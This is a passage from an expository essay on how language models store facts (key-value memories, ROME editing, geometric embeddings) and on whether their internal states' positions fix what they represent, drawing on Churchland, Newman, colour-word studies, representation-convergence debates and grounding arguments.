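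He considers the objection that the technology has changed a great deal since the 1980s. He thinks the changes affect what networks can do but hardly matter for the philosophy, because current models still consist of layers of units with weighted connections. He may be dismissing the objection too quickly. A face network's hidden layer has one activation vector for each picture, whereas a language model's has one for every token in the text, and the model's layers pass information between these vectors. "John" and "Mary" can therefore be at two positions at once, and the model can relate them to each other. The reviewers of *Plato's Camera* thought this kind of linking was missing, and Churchland's picture of a single location on a landscape doesn't describe it.

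Brown also accepts that language models learn from text, whereas most of Churchland's networks learned from images or sounds. He argues that if human writing contains knowledge about the world, a network that maps the patterns in that writing will also know something about the world, though only second-hand. He adds that Churchland often criticised language as a poor medium for representing things, so Churchland's work also gives reasons to criticise models that depend on it.

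The claim that reasoning is the transformation of vectors needs qualifying, because a network with random weights transforms vectors too. On Churchland's view, reasoning would differ from mere arithmetic because its space maps the subject matter. Researchers could check this in the face network by looking at which faces lay near each other. A language model's space might map colours or only the ways people write about colours, and these two kinds of space could look very much alike.

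## Do language models look facts up or locate them?

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for stored facts. Researchers have usually viewed them as lookup tables. Recent experiments on small networks suggest that the arrangement of the embeddings can encode much of what a lookup table would store.

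### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that a feed-forward layer has almost the same form as a memory that matches an input against keys and returns the corresponding values:

output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The layer takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with every key, and f sets negative results to zero. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its key's result. If the result is 3 for one key, 1 for another and 0 for the rest, the output is three times the first value plus the second.

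To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled ten from each layer of a 16-layer language model. For each key, they collected the 25 passages of training text that activated it most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top prediction matched the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

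These layers rarely read an answer from a single entry, though. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its values. Knowing what tends to follow "substitutes" is also different from knowing a fact about the world. But the key-value interpretation is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes knowledge retrieval through keys and values as one interpretation of what a feed-forward layer does.

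### Changing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find the point at which a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and saved its activations. They then added noise to the embeddings for "Space Needle" and ran the model again, which usually stopped it from answering correctly. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one saved activation, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. They called this method causal tracing.

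Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

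To test this, they changed the weights. Their editing method, ROME, finds a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then adds this link to one weight matrix, much as one could move Elm in the town memory without disturbing Oak. Real keys are not at right angles, so ROME uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit the damage to other facts. The edited models also gave the new answer to reworded prompts and mostly kept their answers about other subjects.

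A successful edit shows that a matrix can hold a new link, but not that the model had stored the old fact as a link too. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model of a different design, explains that the method rests on the general observation that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory.

An edit can also succeed in a different layer from the one where the fact seems to be. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Many of the facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although ROME and a related method successfully edit facts by changing layers 4 to 9. A stronger trace at a layer did not predict a more successful edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most others. The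 choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

That last comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But tracing also added almost nothing for other editing methods or for erasing or strengthening a fact, where it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

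Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On their reading, tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, and editing shows where a change would alter the answer. Neither method reveals the format in which the fact is stored. A model that found Seattle through some arrangement of landmarks and cities would still have middle-layer activations that carried the answer, and an edit that added a new link could still override them.

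### Scores from links and scores from positions

Noroozizadeh and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, define the two formats by how a network scores a candidate v after an input u. Write Φ(u) for the embedding of u. In an associative memory, the score is:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The matrix W holds the links between the arbitrary codes. In the simplest geometric memory, the score is:

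score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

There is no separate matrix of links, so the embeddings themselves have to be arranged so that their dot products give the right answers.

Suppose a network learns two separate chains, A1–A2–A3 and B1–B2–B3, from pairs of neighbours only. An associative memory could give each of the six items its own coordinate and put a 1 in W for each link. A geometric memory could use these positions:

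| Item | Position | Item | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | (1, 0.1) | B1 | (0.1, 1) |
| A2 | (1.1, 0) | B2 | (0, 1.1) |
| A3 | (0.9, 0) | B3 | (0, 0.9) |

The scores would then be:

| Pair | Together in training? | Associative score | Geometric score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 and A2 | yes | 1 | 1.1 |
| A2 and A3 | yes | 1 | 0.99 |
| A1 and A3 | no | 0 | 0.9 |
| A1 and B3 | no | 0 | 0.09 |

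Training never paired A1 with A3 or B3, but the geometric memory scores A3 ten times as high as B3. An associative memory can also get from A1 to A3, but it has to apply W twice. The geometric memory's shortcut makes it less precise. The pair A1 and A3 scores almost as high as the real neighbours A2 and A3, so a little noise could make the network output a link that doesn't exist.

A memory that uses dot products isn't necessarily geometric in this sense. If A1, A2 and A3 have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the score is 1 for each real link and 0 for A1 and A3, as in the lookup table. The arrangement of these vectors reflects only the pairs from training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore check whether a network's embeddings also reflect connections several steps long.

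### From the end of a path to its beginning

Their main experiment uses a task that should be easy with a geometric memory and very hard with an associative one. A path-star graph has a centre with many separate paths leading out of it. With 10,000 paths and five nodes on each path beyond the centre, the graph has about 50,000 nodes, all with arbitrary names. The network learned every link in both directions, as a pair of neighbouring nodes. For 75% of the paths, it also practised listing the whole path from the centre outwards when given the node at the far end. It was then tested on the other 25%, whose links it had learned only one at a time.

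Choosing the first node after the centre is the difficult part. If the network stored each link separately, it would have to work back from the far end one link at a time, without writing out the steps. Training offers little guidance, because a network that works almost all the way back still names the wrong node and gets no signal that it was close. In an earlier version of the task, where the graph was in the prompt rather than the weights, networks trained to predict the next token did no better than guessing, even on tiny graphs.

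When the graph was in their weights, transformers succeeded on paths of 6 to 10 steps and graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. In the best cases, they always chose the first node of an unseen path correctly, whereas guessing among 10,000 paths would be right 0.01% of the time. They did this even when the researchers gave them feedback only on that first node, so they hadn't pieced the answer together from the rest of the path. Mamba networks succeeded too.

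The embeddings suggest how the networks did this. The last node of a path was generally closer to the first node of its own path than to those of other paths, just as A3 is closer to A1 than to B1. Choosing a path then takes one comparison, however long the path is. Levin's account depends on this kind of movement between concepts that were never paired.

As a control, the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, so the network could train all its other weights but couldn't rearrange the nodes. After 50,000 passes through the training data, it still hadn't learned the task. The arrangement therefore probably matters, though Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and freezing the embeddings could hinder learning in other ways. A more direct test would be to move one node's embedding in a trained network and see whether its output path changes.

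The arrangement also appeared in networks that had learned only the links and never practised on paths. When the researchers then trained such a network to name first nodes, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths. Its accuracy collapsed as training continued, probably because the new training damaged what it had already stored.

On the large graphs, the networks needed to learn the links in both directions. When trained on only the outward links, they had trouble listing paths from either end. This is surprising if the networks relate items only through dot products, because u · v always equals v · u. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in language models, which often learn "A is B" but fail to infer "B is A". Researchers have taken this as a sign of retrieval-like storage, but the paper notes that it doesn't establish anything about geometry. In small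 graphs, a transformer formed an arrangement even from one-way links, so in the large ones the missing links may have impaired retrieval and not the arrangement.

### Why networks don't just keep the table

It is unclear why a network that can store links separately would also arrange its embeddings. Training on whole paths can't be the reason, since training on the links alone was enough to produce the arrangement. Lack of capacity doesn't explain it either. On small graphs, networks with frozen random embeddings and one trainable matrix memorised every link, so their design allowed a lookup table. For the large graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that one layer can hold roughly as many links as the square of the embedding dimension, which is 160,000 for 400 dimensions.

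A lookup table also isn't harder to learn than an arrangement. On the small graphs, wide networks with frozen embeddings memorised the links in two training steps, whereas an arrangement took 100 or more to form. The arrangement isn't always more compact, either. Storing a ring of 1,000 items by listing each item's next neighbour takes about 10 bits per item, or 10,000 bits in total. Placing the items around a circle, with 500 possible values for each of two coordinates, takes about 18,000 bits.

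The paper acknowledges that a subtler kind of simplicity might still favour the arrangement. Networks don't always form this arrangement, however. When the researchers started the embeddings with larger random numbers and made each training step very small, a network stored a ring of items as separate links. Larger steps, or a penalty on large weights, brought the arrangement back.

To find out where the arrangement comes from, they studied a simpler network that has embeddings but no layers in between. Its embeddings follow the strongest patterns in the table of links, which mathematicians call the top eigenvectors. For the chain A1–A2–A3, we can find these patterns by giving each item a number and then replacing it with the sum of its neighbours' numbers:

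| Starting numbers for A1, A2, A3 | After replacement | Effect on the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1.41, 1) | (1.41, 2, 1.41) | grows by a factor of 1.41 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0) | disappears |
| (1, −1.41, 1) | (−1.41, 2, −1.41) | grows by the same factor and changes sign |

Only the pattern that disappears distinguishes A1 from A3. A network that keeps just the top-row pattern will put A1 and A3 in the same place, although training never paired them. Repeating the replacement corresponds to following longer routes through the graph, and the strong patterns dominate more each time. So a network can learn about distant items from neighbouring pairs by discarding some local detail.

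The simple network did this even with 100 dimensions available for a small ring of items, and it used essentially two of them. Some deeper networks also used patterns like the one in the bottom row, which puts neighbours on opposite sides and items two steps apart on the same side. Their embeddings looked disorderly, but the arrangement still encoded the graph.

This analysis explains what the arrangement looks like. It can't explain why a transformer learns that arrangement instead of an ordinary lookup table, because the simple network has no matrix W to store such a table in. The simple network's embeddings were also tidier than a transformer's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers use a mixture of the two kinds of memory.

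### Embeddings that contain the answers

The path-star graph has only one kind of link, but facts about people come in several kinds, such as birthplace and occupation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied N subjects with R relations each and assigned the answers at random, so that no fact gave any clue to another. They proved that a one-layer transformer can store all these facts with an embedding dimension of order R log N. Their construction uses:

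d = 6R log₂ N + 1

For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, this comes to 1,153 dimensions. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96.

The construction puts the answers in the subject's embedding. If the code for London is (1, −1) and the code for physicist is (1, 1), a physicist born in London has the embedding (1, −1, 1, 1). When the question is about birthplace, a small feed-forward network blocks the second half. It subtracts 2 from each number there and from each number's negative, then sets negative results to zero. Every number is 1 or −1, so all the results become zero. The first half passes through unchanged and gives the code for London. The same network works for every subject because it only has to select the right part of the embedding.

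Ravfogel and colleagues then trained networks to see whether they would find a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the networks could learn all 65,536 facts with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the construction uses. Networks with frozen random embeddings needed 512. Each trained embedding was approximately a sum of vectors, one for each answer, and didn't keep the answers in separate blocks. For each relation, a single linear map could recover the answers almost perfectly, even for subjects that weren't used to fit it.

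They also replaced the part of an embedding that encoded one answer. The network generally switched to the new answer for that relation and kept its answers for the others. In a further test, they froze the trained network, invented a new set of random facts, and calculated embeddings to encode them. With no more training, the network answered many questions about the new facts correctly. A feed-forward network that had memorised the old facts couldn't have done this, so this one must have learned a general way to select answers. Networks that had trained with frozen embeddings scored near chance on the same test.

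These embeddings resemble Smolensky's tensor product, with relations as the roles and answers as the fillers. The errors are also what we would expect if the roles overlapped. In networks with only 48 dimensions, 84% of the wrong answers were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if the network had given someone's employer when asked for their birthplace. By chance, the share would be less than 0.4%. In a network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, it was 39%.

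Both studies call their memories geometric, but the memories serve different functions. The path-star embeddings put connected items near each other, as a map does. The embeddings in Ravfogel and colleagues' networks are more like database rows whose fields have been added together. They make a subject's answers easy to extract, but because the facts are random, the positions have no further relations to reveal.

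### Questions that take several steps

Answering "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" takes two steps. For a network to answer it directly from the embedding of x, that embedding must also include the answers to two-step questions. With 16 relations, there are 256 two-step questions about each subject and more than 65,000 four-step ones. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a network that answers directly can either have embeddings that grow this fast with the number of steps or store the facts in a feed-forward layer whose width grows with the number of facts. They also prove that networks can't do much better at either extreme.

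Writing out the intermediate answer avoids the problem. Once the network has written the wife's name, that name becomes part of its input, and the network fetches the wife's embedding, which encodes who her mother is. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, networks that learned their embeddings and wrote out the steps were almost always right, even with 16 relations and four steps. When networks didn't write out the steps, their accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew.

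Networks in the path-star experiment covered up to ten steps in one go, but all the nodes on a path there have the same first node, so one shared position can serve them all. With random relations, knowing who x's wife is gives no clue to who her mother is, so the network has to store both facts and use them in turn. Positions can replace a chain of lookups only if the facts have a structure that the positions can reflect.

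### Both memories are stored

The networks in both studies still store what they know, since embeddings are weights too. With 4,096 subjects and 128 dimensions, the table of subject embeddings contains 524,288 numbers, or eight for each of the 65,536 facts. Ravfogel and colleagues say their construction needs about as many weights in total as a lookup table would. It moves the facts from the feed-forward layer into the embeddings.

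However a network arranges random facts, it has to store 12 bits for each fact with 4,096 possible answers. Theorists are still working out the limits for lookup tables as well. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives an exact limit for a single matrix of links, using a simplified version of the problem. Under that limit, the number of facts grows almost in proportion to the number of weights.

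A geometric memory also starts with a lookup, because the network has to fetch each word's row from the embedding table. Writing out an intermediate answer helps because it triggers another lookup of this kind. In a geometric memory, the row already carries information about the answer, whereas in the other kind it is an arbitrary code and the facts are stored in a separate matrix. The experiments therefore compare two formats for stored knowledge, and they give no reason to think that locating a fact is an alternative to storing it.

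### From synthetic facts to large models

Ravfogel and colleagues did a preliminary search for the same structure in five pretrained language models, the largest with about 14 billion weights. They trained probes on 42 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director. Each probe took the model's activation at the end of the subject's name and predicted the vector the model uses to score the answer's first token. On a separate set of facts that the models could already recall, the best probes for three of the models were right 53% to 55% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14% to 18% of the time.

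The probes did better in later layers than on the input embeddings. For people, the probes' average score rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where ranking the right answer first scores 1 and ranking it second scores 0.5. Some of the information at the input may come from the names themselves, since a name often suggests a country or a language. The rise fits Meng and colleagues' idea that middle layers add facts about a subject as the model reads the subject's name. A large model might therefore use lookup to build a vector that contains many answers, then select from it as the small networks do, in which case both accounts could be right about different stages.

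A probe shows only that an answer can be read from an activation. Ravfogel and colleagues did not repeat their replacement and transfer tests on the pretrained models, so it is unclear whether those models select answers in the same way.

The path-star result is further from ordinary language. The networks were small or medium-sized, and each node was a single token with no meaning, whereas real names often take several tokens and texts express the same relation in many ways. On a harder graph, whose paths branched at every step, transformers still beat chance, but they did much worse when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also note that language models have had mixed success with questions such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" when answering without writing out the steps. The researchers think the associative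 view is enough for unconnected facts, and that the geometric view is needed only when facts depend on one another.

Editing could help show which format a large model uses for a given group of facts. If a model stores facts in a geometric arrangement, changing one should disturb its neighbours. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric memories are harder to edit for this reason, and cite earlier work that found editing difficult when a network had memorised facts with a ring-like structure. The editing method ROME can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris while leaving most other landmarks alone, which suggests that the model stores such facts fairly independently. But an edit can override what other layers contribute, so it might only add an exception to an arrangement that is still there.

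## Does a state's position settle what it is about?

Even if a language model gets from France to Paris because of where their embeddings lie, its embedding for Paris could be about the city, only about the word "Paris", or about nothing. On the relational view, a state has its content because of its relations to the system's other states. The embedding for Paris would be about the city because its relations to the embeddings for France, Lyon and Berlin match the city's relations to those places.

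This view goes back to work the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman published in 1970. A thought about a lemon isn't yellow or sour, so it can't represent the lemon by resembling it. But someone's thoughts about lemons and limes may be similar to each other and quite unlike a thought about a brick, just as lemons are more like limes than like bricks. Shepard and Chipman called this second-order isomorphism, because the relations among the thoughts resemble the relations among their objects. Laakso and Cottrell relied on the same idea when they compared networks by the distances between each network's states.

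### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman published an objection that applies to any view of this kind. Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structural properties of reality (Culcu 2025, *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*). Newman replied that knowing only structure would be knowing almost nothing, because any collection with enough members has any given structure under some relation.

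Suppose four states in a network form a chain, a–b–c–d, in which a relation R links only neighbours. We can pair them, in order, with four unrelated things, such as the Moon, a teapot, the number 7 and Napoleon, and define a relation S that holds only between the Moon and the teapot, the teapot and 7, and 7 and Napoleon. Then two states stand in R exactly when their partners stand in S, which is all that a structural correspondence requires. The other 23 pairings work too, each with its own S, and so would any other four things. If any relation is allowed, the most we can learn from the chain is that its domain has four members.

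We could insist on a genuine relation, such as being close together or being similar in colour, instead of an invented one like S. A correspondence could then fail, as the traveller's old map did by showing Cedar in the wrong place. But something still has to determine which genuine relation counts. The distances among one small network's states for red, orange and blue had the same proportions as those among the traveller's three towns, so the states' positions can't determine whether the relation that counts is similarity between colours or distance between towns.

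### Structures that fit in two ways

Even when we know the relation, more than one mapping may fit. Suppose five states lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line and stand for freezing, cold, mild, warm and hot weather, with equal steps from each kind of weather to the next. If we reverse the pairing, so that the state at 0 stands for hot and the state at 4 for freezing, every distance still matches, but every state except the one for mild weather has a different meaning.

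Uneven spacing removes the exact symmetry but only partly solves the problem. If the states and the temperatures both lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, the correlation between the two lists of distances is 1 for the correct pairing and still 0.82 for the reversed one. Real networks match their domains only approximately, so a wrong mapping could easily be mistaken for a right one.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment with a similar ambiguity. Researchers gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in small text grids. It could then use other direction words correctly, even when the whole grid was rotated. The relations among the words fitted the rotated grid as well as the normal one, so the examples had to supply the orientation.

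A space with thousands of items may be irregular enough that only one way of pairing them with the items in another space fits well. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the first method for translating text embeddings from one model's space into another's without matching pairs. They trained their system on embeddings of different texts from each model, and it learned a shared space into which it could convert both. The translations had high cosine similarity to the embeddings they were meant to match, even between models with different designs, sizes and training data. Someone who obtained a database containing only embeddings could therefore work out sensitive facts about the original documents.

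This supports Churchland's claim that shape alone can be enough to pair the points of two spaces. But both spaces in these experiments come from human writing. Someone could match a French dictionary to an Italian one without learning what any of the words refer to.

### Colour words and colours

To connect a space to the world, researchers have to compare it with something other than text. Colours are a natural choice because the similarities between them are well studied. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, investigated whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people see colours.

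They used data from 51 English speakers who had named 330 colour samples in their own words. For each of the 18 most common words, they averaged the CIELAB positions of the samples that people had given that name. CIELAB is a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look. They then collected three language models' activations for the same words, for example in "the red skirt is there".

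The researchers checked whether both spaces put similarities in the same order, for instance whether both place violet closer to purple than to olive. Their measure, Kendall's rank correlation, is the share of comparisons on which the two spaces agree minus the share on which they disagree. In sentences that were identical apart from the colour and the object, the model BERT scored 0.24 at its best layer and 0.19 on average, so the two spaces agreed on roughly 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. No significant match remained when the researchers shuffled the colours, so the correspondence is probably real, though loose.

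Another of their tests gave more impressive numbers but is weaker evidence. They fitted a linear map to predict each sample's colour from the average embedding of the words people used for it, weighted by how many people used each word. The share of variation the map explained was about 0.75 higher than with shuffled colours. But the averages already contain people's judgements about the samples. If 30 people call a sample green and 21 call it blue, its average lies between "green" and "blue" wherever the model puts those words. A linear map could probably do nearly as well with arbitrary codes in place of the embeddings, which may be why tables of simple word counts scored 0.70 or more.

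Simple methods also did well on the rank comparison. fastText, an older type of embedding that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and one table of word counts scored 0.17. BERT's 0.24 came from the best of its layers, whereas fastText had only one set of vectors to test. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", tended to match the colours less well. These results suggest that the arrangement comes from how people write about colours, which partly reflects how colours look.

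The models' colour states could still be about something. Abdou and colleagues mention that people blind from birth also know a great deal about which colours are similar, presumably in large part from language.

### Do capable models converge?

The relational view would have better support if models that learn from different sources ended up with the same arrangement. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens as neural networks become more capable. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the networks' internal spaces converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

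An important part of the evidence compares vision models with language models on pictures and their captions. For each picture, we find the ten other pictures that the vision model places nearest to it. For its caption, we find the ten other captions that the language model places nearest. If three of the ten belong to the same picture–caption pairs, the score is 0.3. The alignment of the two models is the average score:

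alignment = (1 / mk) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)|

In this formula, m is the number of pairs, k is the number of neighbours, and A(i) and B(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two models. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, unrelated spaces would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that alignment with vision models rises as language models become more capable. Alignment also rises on global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares similarities among all the inputs instead of only the nearest ones.

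Part of this rise comes from the size of the models rather than from the pictures or captions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models get higher scores even when the two spaces are unrelated. When a model has many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, CKA detects similarity even in pure noise. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Going from 10 layers per model to 40 raises the number of comparisons from 100 to 1,600, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

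To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the choice of the best layers. They took the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed as a threshold, and calculated:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. The following made-up numbers show how an apparent rise can vanish:

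| | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed score | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Threshold from shuffled captions | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Corrected score | 0.125 | 0.123 |

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before correction to 0.45 afterwards. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models, but their distances between inputs did not match more closely. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

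Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that choosing the best match among all layers distorts the corrected scores too, because the threshold rises with the number of dimensions that a model's activations effectively use. In one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend in CKA (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When they instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the language model, corrected CKA kept its original trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

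Other researchers found that neighbour overlap collapses when they use many more inputs but still count only ten neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest items in a large collection are closer together than the ten nearest in a small one. Overlap stays fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. So two models can both place a picture of a beagle among the dogs but differ in which other beagles they place closest to it.

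Shared neighbourhoods support the relational view less than shared distances would. We could stretch some parts of a space and shrink others without changing which points are neighbours, so more mappings preserve neighbourhoods than preserve distances. If models share only neighbourhoods, there are more ways to match their points to the wrong things.

### Dogs and badly lit horses

Even perfect alignment would not determine what the models' states represent, as Landau and Keren argue using Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state of a system usually occurs when a dog is in view, so it seems to represent dogs, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents something that is either a dog or a horse in poor light, so we can't say that the system mistook the horse for a dog. The state could also represent another link in the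 causal chain, such as the light the dog reflects or the image in the eye.

Comparing models doesn't help settle what a state is about. Two vision models might both place badly lit horses among the dogs. They could align perfectly whether the region they share stands for dogs and the horses are misplaced, or it stands for both dogs and badly lit horses. The region's neighbours don't settle the question either. A relational theorist might point out that the region lies close to the one for wolves and far from the one for ponies, but this is true under both descriptions.

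Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence for convergence supports only the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, not that they recover the structure of reality. They allow a weaker reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which the models share a statistical model of whatever produces their data. This reading leaves open what that source is.

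They also suggest that the findings of Gröger and colleagues show the disjunction problem having practical consequences. The connection seems looser, because shuffling captions removes similarity that arises by chance, and the disjunction problem would remain even if none of the similarity were due to chance. Landau and Keren's recommendation to study what a state does for the system that contains it is a better way to make progress. If a model's task is to find dogs, it fails when a horse triggers the state, which gives us a reason to call that an error.

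### Models that learn only from text

It is harder to say what would count as failure for a model whose inputs and outputs are all text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the people. The octopus has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts, so its messages don't seem to be about coconuts.

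Some researchers think structural correspondences answer this worry. If the octopus's internal states mirror the relations among things on the islands, perhaps that is enough to make the states about those things. Williams thinks this conclusion is hasty, because correspondences are so easy to find that a given one may be a coincidence or a by-product. For example, similar colours have names that people use in similar ways, so a model of those uses will automatically match the colours to some extent. The match with language could explain everything the model does, without any contribution from the match with colours. Simple word statistics scored well in the colour study, which makes this a serious possibility.

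Williams argues that, as with inner maps, a correspondence could give a system's internal states content about the world only if the system exploits it, so that its success depends on the match. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids make no difference to how well the frog does. He adds that the system's processing must respond to the relation among its internal states. For example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades.

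These conditions supply the restriction on relations that Newman's objection showed to be missing. The relation among the states must be one the processing responds to, and the relation in the world must be one that success depends on. This excludes the Moon and the teapot, because no task depends on the invented relation S.

But a model that only produces text seems to have only textual tasks, and success at those might depend only on textual facts. Williams replies that we can describe the same behaviour as different tasks. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and few people hear about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people are likely to write.

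Williams proposes that a system's history determines which description is right. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, but it has this habit because those things have usually been flies. Its task is therefore to catch flies, and it fails if it catches a pellet. Most language models are first trained to predict the next token, which reinforces probable continuations whether or not they are true. Many are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers, and the raters may be told to favour honest and helpful ones. Williams argues that such a model has its habits partly because its answers were true, so its success can depend on facts about the world.

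One weakness of this argument is that raters reward what they believe. If they haven't heard about Kraków, they will reward "Warsaw" too. Williams could answer that rewarding people's beliefs about capitals tends to produce true answers because those beliefs generally follow the facts. But what people write generally follows the facts too, so the two kinds of training may differ less than he suggests, unless the raters check answers against something beyond their own opinions.

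A model that has learned only to predict text could still exploit a correspondence with the world. To imitate someone who knows little geography, it might start from the real capitals and change some of them. Williams suggests testing for this by adjusting a model's internal geometry to bring it closer to either the real pattern of countries and capitals or the pattern of words that occur together, and seeing which change improves its performance more. The comparison is possible because the two patterns differ. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers should judge a model trained only on prediction by how probable its outputs are, and a model with further training by whether its outputs are true. Existing experiments that shift a model's activations for places have not compared the two patterns in this way.

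### Causes and history

Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that relations among states are enough to settle what a state is about. They begin with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Vectors that get their meaning only from other vectors have the same problem. There are indefinitely many coherent networks of such states, so something besides coherence has to pick out the one that fits our world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, considers the problem unsolved but agrees that solving it requires a direct connection between states and things in the world.

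Words like "and" and "or" may be exceptions. Their meaning arguably consists entirely in how they combine with other expressions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model could learn everything there is to know about them from text. Position might therefore settle their meaning, although they don't refer to any object in the world.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to refer to a thing. The state must carry information about the thing through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The causal connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because a chain of testimony connects them to people who have. On this view, the chain also extends to language models.

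Williams sees a difficulty here. People often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But testimony about uranium works even though uranium is hardly ever nearby, so the connection between a word and a thing probably doesn't have to be a correlation between the word and the thing's presence.

To meet the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on further training for accuracy, as Williams does. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, objects that this training mostly controls a model's outputs and doesn't significantly change its internal representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière's description of selection in a 2026 blog post about their paper suggests an answer. On their description, internal states that help a model give true answers persist through the training because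 they carry useful information, so selection can give a state a function without changing it. But if the training leaves most of a model's states unchanged, many of them may have persisted whether or not they were useful. To show that a particular state was selected, we would need to show that it would have changed if it had led to false answers.

The post also argues, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough without further training, especially in domains with strict rules, such as board games. Adding images or a robot body does not necessarily help. A model that processes pictures might represent only patterns of pixels, unless its training selects states for the information they carry about the things pictured. Some newer robot models meet this requirement better because they learn from combinations of images, instructions and movements, and their success depends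 on what happens in the world.

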